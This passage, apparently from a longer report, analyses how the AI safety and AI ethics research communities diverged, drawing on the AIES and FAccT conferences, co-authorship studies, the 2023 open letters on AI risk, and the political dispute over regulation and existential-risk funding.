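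Companies may tolerate criticism at an academic meeting because it does them little harm, and sponsoring the meeting may even make them look open-minded. That would be mild ethics washing, but it would not explain why there are so few papers on catastrophic risk, since companies could tolerate those just as easily.

### Reviewers and later chairs

Conferences often recruit reviewers from their past authors. If those reviewers prefer work like their own, the larger community's lead can grow every year without anyone intending it. At the first AIES, 15 of the 44 committee members also had papers in the program.

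This mechanism is plausible, but the figures do not show that it had much effect. The committee grew from 219 people in 2024 to 690 in 2025, so at least 471 of the 2025 reviewers had not served the year before. Many could still have been past authors, since AIES had accepted about 600 papers by then. The published acceptance figures are not broken down by subject, so outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers rejected safety papers more often than others.

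The organizers also recruit reviewers from outside the conference. For 2026 they invited people to nominate themselves and "shape the field, not just follow it". One copy of the invitation, AoIR's *AIES 2026 invites PC members!*, went to the mailing list of the Association of Internet Researchers, whose members mostly study the internet's social and cultural effects. An open call is fairer than private invitations, but the response depends on who sees it. If the call did not also reach forums that alignment researchers use, it would have brought in mostly ethics reviewers.

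The conference's leadership changed less than its reviewers did. Nicholas Mattei, a program chair in 2025, was on the 2018 committee, as were Dignum and the philosopher S. Matthew Liao. AIES's *Organizing Committee* (2026) lists Dignum and Liao among that year's chairs. Emanuelle Burton, another 2025 program chair, had reviewed student work in 2018. None of the chairs in 2025 or 2026 came from the safety organizations represented on the original committee. This might reflect the organizers' preferences, or perhaps few safety researchers wanted to spend months running the conference. Chairs choose the keynotes and write the call for papers, so a community that stops supplying chairs will probably lose keynotes before its papers disappear from the program.

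### The break with AAAI

In 2018, AI researchers already going to AAAI's conference could attend AIES at little extra cost. By 2025 the chairs were describing AIES as "full-fledged" and "independent". dblp's *AIES 2024* (2024) lists the 2024 meeting in San Jose in October, months apart from AAAI's usual winter dates. People now had to value AIES enough to make a separate trip.

Technical papers remained common in Madrid, including work on federated learning (training a shared model without pooling the data), fairness metrics, reinforcement learning and safety, although we would expect the separation from AAAI to discourage technical researchers, including many who work on safety. The separation may explain the decline of machine morality somewhat better, because researchers who build robots and rule-following agents had good reasons to attend AAAI anyway. This is only a guess, and the arrival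 of chatbots may also explain it.

Independence also helped AIES as a mixed forum, because it could move to Europe, choose its own dates and attract lawyers and philosophers who would never have attended a technical AI conference. In both 2018 and 2026, the organizers let authors publish only a one-page abstract in the proceedings and save the full paper for a journal. This helped philosophers and lawyers in particular, but safety researchers could have used it too.

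### Growth without replacement

Between 2018 and 2025, core safety and alignment papers rose from 5 to 18, a factor of 3.6, and all other papers rose from 55 to 220, a factor of four. This fits growth on both sides much better than the loss of one community. The biggest increase was in work on how people use AI in schools, hospitals, offices and government, and most of that work belongs to ethics in the broad sense.

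Yet the program did drift toward ethics, even though the balance of papers stayed almost the same. In 2018, safety donors, reviewers and prizewinners were much more visible than the five safety papers alone would have made them. By 2025, safety's share of the program roughly matched its 8 percent share of the papers, with about one session out of eleven and no keynote. Someone who remembered the superhuman intelligence panel and the Future of Life Institute's name on the program could easily believe that safety papers had once been common at AIES.

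Safety papers kept a steady share of the AIES program, but safety research grew quickly outside the conference during these years, so the 18 papers in Madrid were probably a smaller part of the field's work than the five in New Orleans had been.

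## Where researchers publish and with whom they write

Safety researchers who never submit to AIES find readers, reviewers and employers elsewhere, as do ethics researchers who avoid the large machine-learning conferences. If the two communities earn credit in separate places, a mixed forum has to compete with both sets of venues, as the venue-prestige explanation predicts. Two recent studies, one of co-authorship and one of texts, help to show how far apart the communities are.

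### FAccT and the careers it supports

FAccT, the conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, is the main alternative to AIES for ethics researchers, and it publishes more AI ethics research than AIES does. It was never a mixed forum, because safety was not part of its purpose.

In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) classified the 224 papers from the first four meetings, often under more than one topic. Fairness came up in 69 percent of the papers, and transparency and accountability in 26 percent each. Seventeen percent dealt with "long-term impact", but the most common subject under that heading was trust and disinformation, not catastrophic risk.

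Sixty-one percent of the papers were labeled science or engineering, and 30 percent humanities, social sciences or arts. About a tenth were law and slightly more were philosophy. This mixture is possible because FAccT can reward people from departments with different customs. A computer scientist gets a peer-reviewed conference paper, which computing departments value much as other departments value journal articles. Lawyers and philosophers could publish just an abstract, as at AIES, and 38 of the 224 papers were published that way.

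The rewards are less certain for people early in their careers. Laufer and colleagues sent a survey to 918 authors, reviewers and organizers, and 60 replied. On a five-point scale, they gave FAccT 3.95 for exposing its members to other disciplines, but only 3.11 for the effect of mixed backgrounds on peer review. Some suggested separate tracks and reviewers for each field, though one objected that this would create silos. Others worried that a link with FAccT was risky for junior researchers, or that the conference isolated people who cared about values from the rest of computer science. Too few people replied to tell how common these worries were.

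The survey also asked which values FAccT should take up next. Safety was among the answers, along with privacy, care and sustainability.

### The dispute over company money

FAccT's own arguments in these years were about companies. *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023) lists $365,000 in sponsorship for the 2022 meeting, 71 percent of it from companies. Amazon, DeepMind, Sony AI and the foundation Luminate gave $75,000 each, and no safety donor was on the list. Sponsors covered nearly half of all expenses, and registration fees alone would not have covered essentials such as rooms and streaming.

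FAccT's steering committee could vote against a sponsor, and for 2022 it rejected Google and Meta. Barocas and Hildebrandt worried that such votes might exclude only companies in the news, although other sponsors had much in common with them. They were also wary of relying on foundations, because a largely academic conference would then compete for grants with civil-society organizations, which cannot turn to industry as easily. They found that FAccT already got a larger share of its money from non-industry sources than other computer science conferences did, so a researcher who left over sponsorship would have had trouble finding one that relied less on industry.

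The companies probably had more influence through the researchers they employed than through sponsorship. Microsoft gave $5,000, the smallest amount on the list. Yet Microsoft (2022) advertised 17 accepted papers, a keynote and two tutorials at that meeting, and named nine people on the steering committee, including Barocas.

Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) made the harshest criticism, arguing in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* that companies used FAccT to certify their own commitment to ethics. Their main example was a 2021 paper that audited software from Pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants. Pymetrics funded the university researchers and set the criteria for the audit. Four of the paper's eight authors, including the company's chief executive, worked for Pymetrics. In return, the researchers could examine source code that the company otherwise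 kept secret.

Young and colleagues wanted more room for advocates and activists, open conflict in place of consensus, and fuller disclosure of interests, as in medical research. FAccT already had a track for critique called CRAFT, which the privacy group EPIC describes in *ACM FAccT Conference* as a bridge to people in journalism, organizing, art and advocacy. Young and colleagues thought even this track turned critics' work into an appearance of agreement.

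One audit cannot show how much companies changed FAccT's research overall. Even so, the complaint resembles Access Now's about the Partnership on AI, because critics in both cases thought a company-funded forum softened their position. But FAccT could publish the complaint against it in its own proceedings, which gives people with strong objections more reason to stay.

### Why safety researchers use forums and preprints

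Conferences matter less to how people enter the safety community. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe it as an "epistemic community", a group that shares both its values and its ways of producing knowledge. They studied four activities that hold it together:

- web forums and career advice
- forecasts about AI
- research papers
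- prize competitions.

Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the usual path into the safety community with an imaginary undergraduate who joins a student group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and follows debates on web forums. The student then takes a job at a company that builds language models and, after work, reads safety papers posted on the same forums. The story doesn't mention any conferences. Ahmed and colleagues looked only at the safety community, so their account doesn't show whether ethics researchers recruit in similar ways.

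In 2022, the Alignment Forum and preprints (papers posted online before peer review) accounted for a large portion of published alignment research, according to *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022). The Alignment Forum is a selective offshoot of LessWrong, a discussion site popular with safety researchers.

Several researchers explain the habit in *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, published by Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in AI. Adam Gleave of the research group FAR.AI says that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference starts. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel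 there is no time to write papers at all.

In 2023, David Krueger, a safety researcher with a paper at AIES in 2026, collected blunter reasons for not publishing. Safety researchers outside universities told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were too busy.

Few of these reasons concern ordinary prestige, but Krueger also says that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe", so work on it would have earned little credit in a computer science department. The safety community rewarded it instead. To join the Alignment Forum, a newcomer has to win existing members' trust by posting good work, and a job in alignment is not enough. Colleagues, employers and funders also read those posts, so a well-received one can help a safety career as a FAccT paper helps a fairness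 researcher.

Some safety researchers prefer to publish through forums and preprints. In the comments under *Publish or perish*, a LessWrong post that urged safety researchers to make their work readable to academics, a former neuroscientist called waiting for peer review "an insane slowdown". But in *An alignment journal coming soon*, the founders of a planned journal for alignment research concede that forums and preprints, though fast, do little to certify quality or give work standing with institutions. They plan to pay reviewers and credit them by name. Transformer reports complaints from language-processing researchers that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore the established conferences and then rediscover existing methods.

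Peer-reviewed publication still helps safety researchers who want an academic or industry career in machine learning. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the field's three leading conferences, are the most useful to them because employers with no interest in safety still value papers published there. An AIES paper probably helps them less. Alignment is also now popular with computer science students, so the old reason for avoiding universities is getting weaker.

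Laboratory reports come out faster than conference papers, but a company decides what its staff may publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, legal and communications staff examined drafts for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to pass this review. Ethics researchers have had the same trouble. Young and colleagues write that Google tried to censor a paper on the dangers of large language models that Timnit Gebru co-wrote for FAccT 2021 while she worked there.

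### Counting papers at twelve conferences

The most detailed evidence on who works with whom comes from Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, released in December 2025 and later published in the proceedings of a conference for both communities. They collected 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025.

To pick out the relevant papers, they first searched for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "red teaming", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "labor rights". This left 11,831 papers, many of them irrelevant. They then used a language model to check from each title and abstract whether the paper was mainly about safety or ethics, which reduced the total to 6,442. Two people reviewed 120 of the model's classifications, and one agreed with 109 of them and the other with 113.

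| Conference | Relevant papers |
|---|---|
| Five language-processing conferences | 2,156 |
| NeurIPS | 1,038 |
| FAccT | 814 |
| AAAI's main conference | 779 |
| ICLR | 602 |
| AIES | 535 |
| ICML | 406 |
| SaTML, on secure and trustworthy machine learning | 112 |

The search terms also determined which community a paper belonged to. A paper with only safety terms counted as pure safety, one with only ethics terms as pure ethics, and any other as mixed. This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones.

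These totals show that ethics researchers also publish at general conferences. FAccT, AIES and SaTML together contributed 1,461 papers. Even if all of those were purely about ethics, the other 1,498 ethics papers, just over half of the total, must have appeared at the general conferences. The two communities therefore publish at many of the same meetings. They can easily coexist at large machine-learning conferences, where thousands of people attend and nobody has to hear a talk outside their own subject.

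### How closed are the two networks?

Roytburg and Miller built a co-author network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of the papers. They assigned each person to a community by adding up the search terms in that person's papers. Homophily, the share of links that join people in the same community, was 83.1 percent.

Their separate figures for safety (73.5 percent) and ethics (68.2 percent) imply that for every 100 co-author links between safety researchers, there were about 77 between ethics researchers and 36 between the two communities. The separation looks large, since only about half of the links would have stayed within one community if people had chosen co-authors without regard to community.

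Part of this separation comes from the method, however. A joint paper adds its search terms to the record of everyone who wrote it. If an author's record contains only safety terms, so does every paper they wrote. Their co-authors therefore have safety terms too and cannot count as pure ethics, so a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never be co-authors in this network. Every link between the communities must involve someone with a mixed record, whom Roytburg and Miller presumably assigned to the nearer side.

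Writing together also makes two people's labels more similar, which automatically raises homophily. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by randomly shuffling the labels among authors, but shuffled labels lack this effect, so the test cannot correct for it. A better test would label each co-author in a pair using only the papers the two did not write together. Without such a test, it is hard to know how much of the 83.1 percent reflects a real preference for one's own community.

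Of the 4,564 authors, 51 percent were mixed, 27 percent were pure safety and 22 percent were pure ethics, which makes the division look less sharp. But the mixed share overstates the overlap, because a single term can make a record mixed and some of the terms are very general. "Validation" counts as a safety term and "copyright" as an ethics term, so someone with ten papers on attacks against models and one mention of copyright would count as a mixed author.

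Roytburg and Miller also counted the co-authorship links separating researchers. Of the pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9 percent were connected within five links, compared with 21.5 percent when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled.

| Steps | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Up to 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
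| Up to 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

The middle column shows that, within five steps, an ethics researcher was more likely to be connected to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher, which does not fit the picture of two closed groups. The safety network is dense, while the ethics network is scattered, perhaps because lawyers, philosophers and social scientists tend to write alone or in small teams. At seven steps, the difference between mixed pairs and the average for pairs from the same community was no longer statistically significant.

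### Do a few people hold the communities together?

Roytburg and Miller concluded that contact between the safety and ethics communities depends on a small number of researchers whose co-authorships connect the two. They traced the shortest chain of co-authors from each safety researcher to each ethics researcher. The best-connected 1 percent of authors were on 58.0 percent of these chains, and the best-connected 5 percent were on 88.1 percent.

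This is much less striking when compared with the results for shuffled labels, where the top 1 percent were still on 52.9 percent of the chains and the top 5 percent on 86.4 percent. Nearly all of the concentration therefore arises because a few people have very many co-authors, and the shortest route between any two researchers tends to run through them. Only about five percentage points for the top 1 percent, and fewer than two for the top 5 percent, are related to safety and ethics.

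The same problem affects the claim that the connection is fragile. After Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the top 1 percent's share fell to zero, but it also fell to zero with shuffled labels, probably because those 100 included the whole top 1 percent. Well-connected authors are still worth inviting to a mixed forum because they know people in both communities, but there is little evidence that they form a special class of mediators.

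Random labels are also a weak baseline, because specialists in machine translation and in computer vision would presumably write mostly with others in their field even without a dispute between them. Roytburg and Miller suggest that two arguments lie behind the separation: that focusing on existential risk distracts from present harms, and that engineers find the recommendations of ethics researchers too vague to build into a model. Co-authorship data cannot distinguish the effects of these arguments from those of ordinary specialization. Comparing ethics and safety with other pairs of neighboring fields would show whether they are unusually far apart.

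### Texts that grow more alike

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's March 2026 comparison of 3,550 papers suggests a different conclusion. Because they had no safety conference to draw on, they took most of their safety papers from laboratories and individual researchers. These include many reports and preprints that Roytburg and Miller excluded, but no blog posts.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to turn each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The average similarity between safety and ethics papers from the same year rose over time. They also compared each paper with the overall average of the other field and found that safety papers were moving toward ethics more than ethics papers were moving toward safety.

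They warn that AI writing tools may account for some of the recent convergence, because they make all scientific prose sound alike. That is plausible, but such tools should move both fields, so they explain the one-sided movement less well. Alternatively, the safety community's membership may have changed. The laboratories on the list include several AI governance institutes, whose papers naturally use words like "accountability" and "regulation". If governance researchers joined the safety community, as Bo and colleagues' account of its widening suggests, the average safety paper would move closer to ethics even if no technical researcher changed subject.

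Some of the overlap is in topics. Ethics papers have recently begun to cover jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards), and the sources of training data are now discussed in both fields.

Two groups' texts can become more similar even if the groups don't write together, because two teams may study the same chatbot without meeting. Part of the apparent disagreement may also come from how each pair of researchers classified papers. Roytburg and Miller went by wording, so they probably counted the alignment papers at AIES as safety, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted them as ethics.

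### From papers to forums

Neither study follows a single forum over time, so neither can show whether one drifted. Roytburg and Miller pooled six years of papers into one network, which would look the same if every safety paper at AIES had gone to NeurIPS instead, with the same authors and search terms. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared years, but only for whole fields. Papers also don't show who pays for a meeting, who sits on its committees or why someone stopped coming.

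The studies describe the supply of people and papers that a forum can draw on. Roytburg and Miller found 510 relevant papers in 2020 and 1,871 in 2024, so a conference that accepted the same number every year would have taken a shrinking share of the papers in both fields. They also published their data and code, so someone could repeat the analysis for each conference and year. For now, the count of AIES papers by title is better evidence of how one mixed conference changed.

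That count and these publishing habits support only part of the venue-prestige explanation. Safety researchers had faster ways to reach the readers they wanted, which helps to explain why AIES received so few of their papers from its first year. This constant disadvantage would not explain a change in safety's share at AIES, but that share hardly changed. Prestige also explains little about expert groups or summits, because people don't take part in them to publish papers.

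## The open letters of 2023 and the political fight over existential risk

Signing an open letter does little for an academic career, but it makes the signer's position public. Between March and June 2023, groups from the two communities published three statements about AI, and critics of the first published an angry reply. These statements were very brief forums. People could choose whether to join without having to meet, and outsiders can compare the lists of signatories.

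### The pause letter and its critics

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) appeared on March 22, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute called on all laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree. The letter now has 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who had shared the best-paper award at the first AIES. Ó hÉigeartaigh explained why he signed on the BBC, according to CSER's *Response to Pause Giant AI Experiments*.

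The text was more mixed than its reputation suggested. Its four opening questions about what people should allow concerned propaganda, the loss of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and the loss of control over civilization. Many ethics researchers also wanted measures it proposed, including audits, liability for harm and watermarks on synthetic media. Its first footnote cited twelve works, including a 2022 AIES paper and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on large language models published at FAccT after Google tried to censor it.

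Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the other signatories learned of the letter only when asked to sign. An ethics researcher outside that small group could therefore accept or reject the finished text, but not change it.

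On March 31, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell rejected the open letter calling for an AI pause. They agreed with some of its recommendations, including watermarking, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, as Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reports. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, attributes the harms of automated systems to the people and companies that deploy them. On this view, warnings about "powerful digital minds" shift blame from owners to machines, and regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative working conditions.

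Other ethics researchers objected for more practical reasons. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton complained that a pause would do nothing about misinformation, unpaid use of artists' work or security leaks, according to Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023). In the AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, Sarah Myers West called the letter a distraction from urgently needed enforcement.

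People also objected to the letter's sponsor. *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reports that Mitchell told Reuters the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* notes that the Musk Foundation gave the institute about $4.2 million in 2021. None of these critics is known to have been asked to sign, so they opposed the letter publicly but did not necessarily refuse an invitation.

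The number of signatures is a poor measure of support within either community. Early versions of the list of signatories included Yann LeCun of Meta and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, neither of whom had signed. The institute blamed malicious entries made after the letter leaked, and began verifying new names.

### The extinction statement and the FAccT statement

On May 30, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it by its release, according to Goudarzi (2023) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

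The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk proposed no pause or law and did not say who should act. This made it easy for the heads of the companies targeted by the pause letter to sign, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all did. Meta's leaders did not, as the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes. The release also called it crucial to address AI's present harms, but the statement did not mention them.

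Most of the safety funders from the earlier sections signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz signed, as did Holden Karnofsky and at least four of his colleagues at Open Philanthropy. But the funders were not completely divided. Jason Burnett also signed, as chair of the board of the Packard Foundation, which joined the ten-foundation commitment to public-interest AI that November.

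A few signatories, such as the AI ethics lead at Google Photos, had ethics in their job titles. But the four "Stochastic Parrots" authors did not sign, nor did Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, or Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems.

The ethics community published its own statement in June, during the FAccT conference in Chicago. More than 150 people signed at first, including Alondra Nelson and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had both advised the Biden White House, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*. FAccT now lists more than 250 names, with Gebru, Buolamwini, Raji, Narayanan and Kapoor among them. The signers asked policymakers to rely on years of research about harmful AI and to use the tools already available for designing, auditing and resisting AI systems.

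At least ten people signed both the extinction statement and the FAccT statement, about 4 percent of the FAccT list:

- Brian Christian, Vincent Conitzer, Andrew Critch, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Atoosa Kasirzadeh
- Zachary Kenton, David Krueger, Nicolas Moës, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Roman Yampolskiy.

Ó hÉigeartaigh signed all three documents. Most of the ten work on safety or AI governance, so the crossing was mostly in one direction. The wording helps explain this. The FAccT statement never mentions extinction, so a safety researcher could sign it without giving up a belief, but an ethics researcher who signed the extinction statement would have had to accept the claim about probability that the communities disputed.

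| | Pause letter | Extinction statement | FAccT statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Future of Life Institute | Center for AI Safety | FAccT's executive committee |
| Request | Six-month pause in training more powerful models | Make extinction risk a global priority | Base policy on existing research and tools |
| Signatures | 31,810 | More than 350 at release | More than 150 at release, later over 250 |
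| Signers from the other community | Never counted | A few people in ethics posts | Most of the ten people above |

In October 2023, the Future of Life Institute wrote a broader letter with the youth organization Encode Justice, asking for three American policies against both present harms and emerging threats, according to the institute's *FLI Open Letters*.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

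In Scientific American in 2023, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued that the real threat from AI was wrongful arrests, surveillance and discrimination, not the end of humanity. Buolamwini argued that ranking hypothetical dangers above existing ones moves money and lawmakers' attention away from people AI is already harming. Four researchers writing in the magazine *Noema* described how this could happen. People and institutions have limited attention and take cues from each other about what matters.

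But the argument depends on more than limited attention. Talk of extinction must also take attention from present harms rather than from other subjects, such as tax policy, and it must take away more than it brings them by making AI a bigger subject overall.

Safety researchers and their allies answered their critics in several ways. In June 2023, a *Nature* editorial had told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar* replied that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to study extinction, but it does not show that the attention takes nothing away from other problems. The Future of Life Institute answered that concerns about existential risk and present harms are not mutually exclusive, and that it had supported the EU's AI Act and action against misleading claims about AI.

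*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the claim that talk of extinction inflates investment and so distracts from present harms. It offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people worry about extinction. It also doubts that companies talk about extinction to hide other harms. OpenAI's agreements with its staff, for example, restricted discussion of all harms, which suggests that the company wanted to prevent such discussion more than to redirect it. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from present harms.

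In *Attention on Existential Risk from AI Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, written at the end of 2023, Erich Grunewald looked for evidence of such a distraction. Grunewald works in AI governance and places himself closer to the safety side. President Biden's executive order that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, although existential risk had been in the news for months. Prominent ethics researchers gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before. Grunewald counted the British government's summit at Bletchley Park as weak evidence that attention had shifted away from current harms.

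Google searches gave a less clear result. Grunewald estimated how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 ethics-related topics, people and organizations, after allowing for interest in AI as a whole. For ten, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. It was positive for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, and negative for copyright and the search topic "AI ethics", though the effect on "AI ethics" was tiny. He admits that the model probably leaves out other causes.

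His data on grants are more directly relevant to forums. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the league $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Its support for DAIR rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. These figures make a sudden loss of funding unlikely, but they cover few organizations, and the grants might have been larger without the competition. Foundations also plan grants months ahead, so some decisions may have preceded the letters.

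Grunewald concluded that the argument about distraction was not worth having, because people who agreed about the size of each risk would stop disagreeing about how to divide attention. But El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, repeated the charge of distraction against two new publications that predicted disaster from superintelligent AI.

### The experiments of Hoes and Gilardi

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best test of the distraction argument. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

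The researchers assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short introductions, one group about catastrophic risks from AI, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

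The table shows the average change in ratings among people who read about existential risk. "Clear" means the result remained statistically significant after a correction for the large number of tests.

| Rating | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28, clear | +0.25, clear |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18, clear | +0.12, not clear |
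| Immediate harm is likely (1 to 10) | +0.36, not clear | +0.07, no effect |
| Immediate harm would matter (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, no effect |

Reading about extinction made people more worried about it, but there was no consistent sign that it made them less worried about anything else. The drop of 0.42 is the only result that fits the distraction argument. It narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the third experiment, which had more participants and in which each participant rated every statement instead of one per category. Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

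The experiments do not prove that the distraction claim "simply is not true", although *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, cites them as proof. A participant can give every harm on the list a high rating, but a foundation has a limited budget, a Senate committee has a limited number of hearings, and a conference has perhaps four keynotes, so one subject can push out another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the result leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

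Hoes and Gilardi measured reactions to a few headlines read on one occasion. A similar experiment that asked program officers or legislative staff to divide a fixed budget or a fixed number of meetings would more directly test what critics fear. So would a study of what a foundation stopped funding after it took up existential risk.

### Money, influence and regulatory capture

The dispute became more openly political in autumn 2023. Politico reported in October that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid for AI fellows in Senate offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics said the fellows focused officials on distant dangers and on rules that would suit the leading laboratories. Horizon denied that it was promoting particular policies. Officials with no AI expert on staff have good reason to welcome a fellow paid by someone else, so the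 arrangement could affect the agenda even if nobody gave the fellows instructions.

The safety side also had more money than its critics may have realized. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites a 2024 report that the Future of Life Institute had received over $600 million, more than 60 times Musk's 2015 gift and more than the Humanity AI coalition's five-year pledge. Most of the money came from Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who also signed the extinction statement.

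Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep out smaller competitors. Ethics researchers suspected that company heads had signed the extinction statement for this purpose. In the AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*, the signatories warned that treating a narrow part of the industry as the main experts on AI risk would further concentrate its power and produce unsuitable rules.

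The companies' later conduct only partly fits the suspicion. In 2024 California's legislature passed S.B. 1047, a bill largely about catastrophic risk. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. Companies that wanted rules about extreme risks should have supported the bill. But a company might welcome a federal license that its rivals could not afford and still fight a state law that made it liable for disasters.

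Companies also used the distraction argument. Grunewald quotes Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, warning in November 2023 that futuristic predictions could crowd out nearer problems. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called debates about extinction an absurd use of people's time. So an executive's view of existential risk is weak evidence of whether they want regulation.

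By 2025 opponents of regulation were also making the charge of regulatory capture. That October David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators. Ethics researchers had made this accusation in 2023 because they wanted stronger rules for AI companies, while Sacks was arguing that states regulated AI too much. Anyone who repeated the accusation now risked sounding like an ally of the White House.

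The political fight later drew campaign money. Leading the Future, a group of super PACs (committees that can spend without limit on American elections), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It opposes most state regulation of AI. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Both groups back Republicans and Democrats.

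The same month, the Department of War gave Anthropic an ultimatum after the company sought assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The ethics community had long opposed both uses. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute responded that lawmakers should write such limits into law. The department then labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the label in September 2026, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

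### Did existential risk become a party issue?

Existential risk has become a political subject in the United States, but it is not clearly associated with either party. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70 percent of the 1,001 American voters surveyed by the polling company YouGov in July 2023 agreed with the wording of the extinction statement. If the electorate is split into two equal camps, at least 40 percent of each must have agreed.

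Later polls on AI in general also found little difference between the parties. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that about half of Republicans and half of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, though Republicans trusted the government more to regulate it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between regulatory proposals. Left-right ideology did not strongly predict whether they preferred safety to innovation, government rules to self-regulation, or international rules to national ones. People who saw AI mainly as a risk were much more likely to favor safety.

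Politicians have been harder to divide into opposing camps than the White House's attacks suggest. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. In March 2026 Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies to work with the institute on training for crisis counselors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps.

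Florida's project was about a present harm, possibly for tactical reasons. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilization, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. A safety organization that wants public support therefore has a reason to campaign on subjects close to the ethics community's own. This is almost the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts, although chatbot companions are only one of that community's concerns.

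### How a public fight could change a guest list

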